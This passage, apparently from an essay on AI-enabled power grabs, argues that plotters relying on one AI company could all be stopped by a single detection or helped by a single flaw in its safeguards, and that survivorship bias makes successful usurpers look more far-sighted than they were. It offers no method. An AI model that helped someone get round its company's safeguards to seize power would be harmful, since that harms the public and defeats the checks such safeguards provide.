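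These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If all the plotters relied on the same AI company, the company could stop them all by detecting one, or a single flaw in its safeguards could help them all. Governments also learn from what happens to their neighbours, so later plotters may face better defences.

People who gain unchecked power will probably look more far-sighted than they were. If 1,000 ambitious people each face ten contests with even odds, about one will win all ten by luck. Biographers will read a plan into what he did, and others may copy it without knowing how many people failed with the same plan. A careful adviser would tell a prime minister that a 3% chance of success isn't worth the risk of prison, but people who overrate their chances will be more likely to try.
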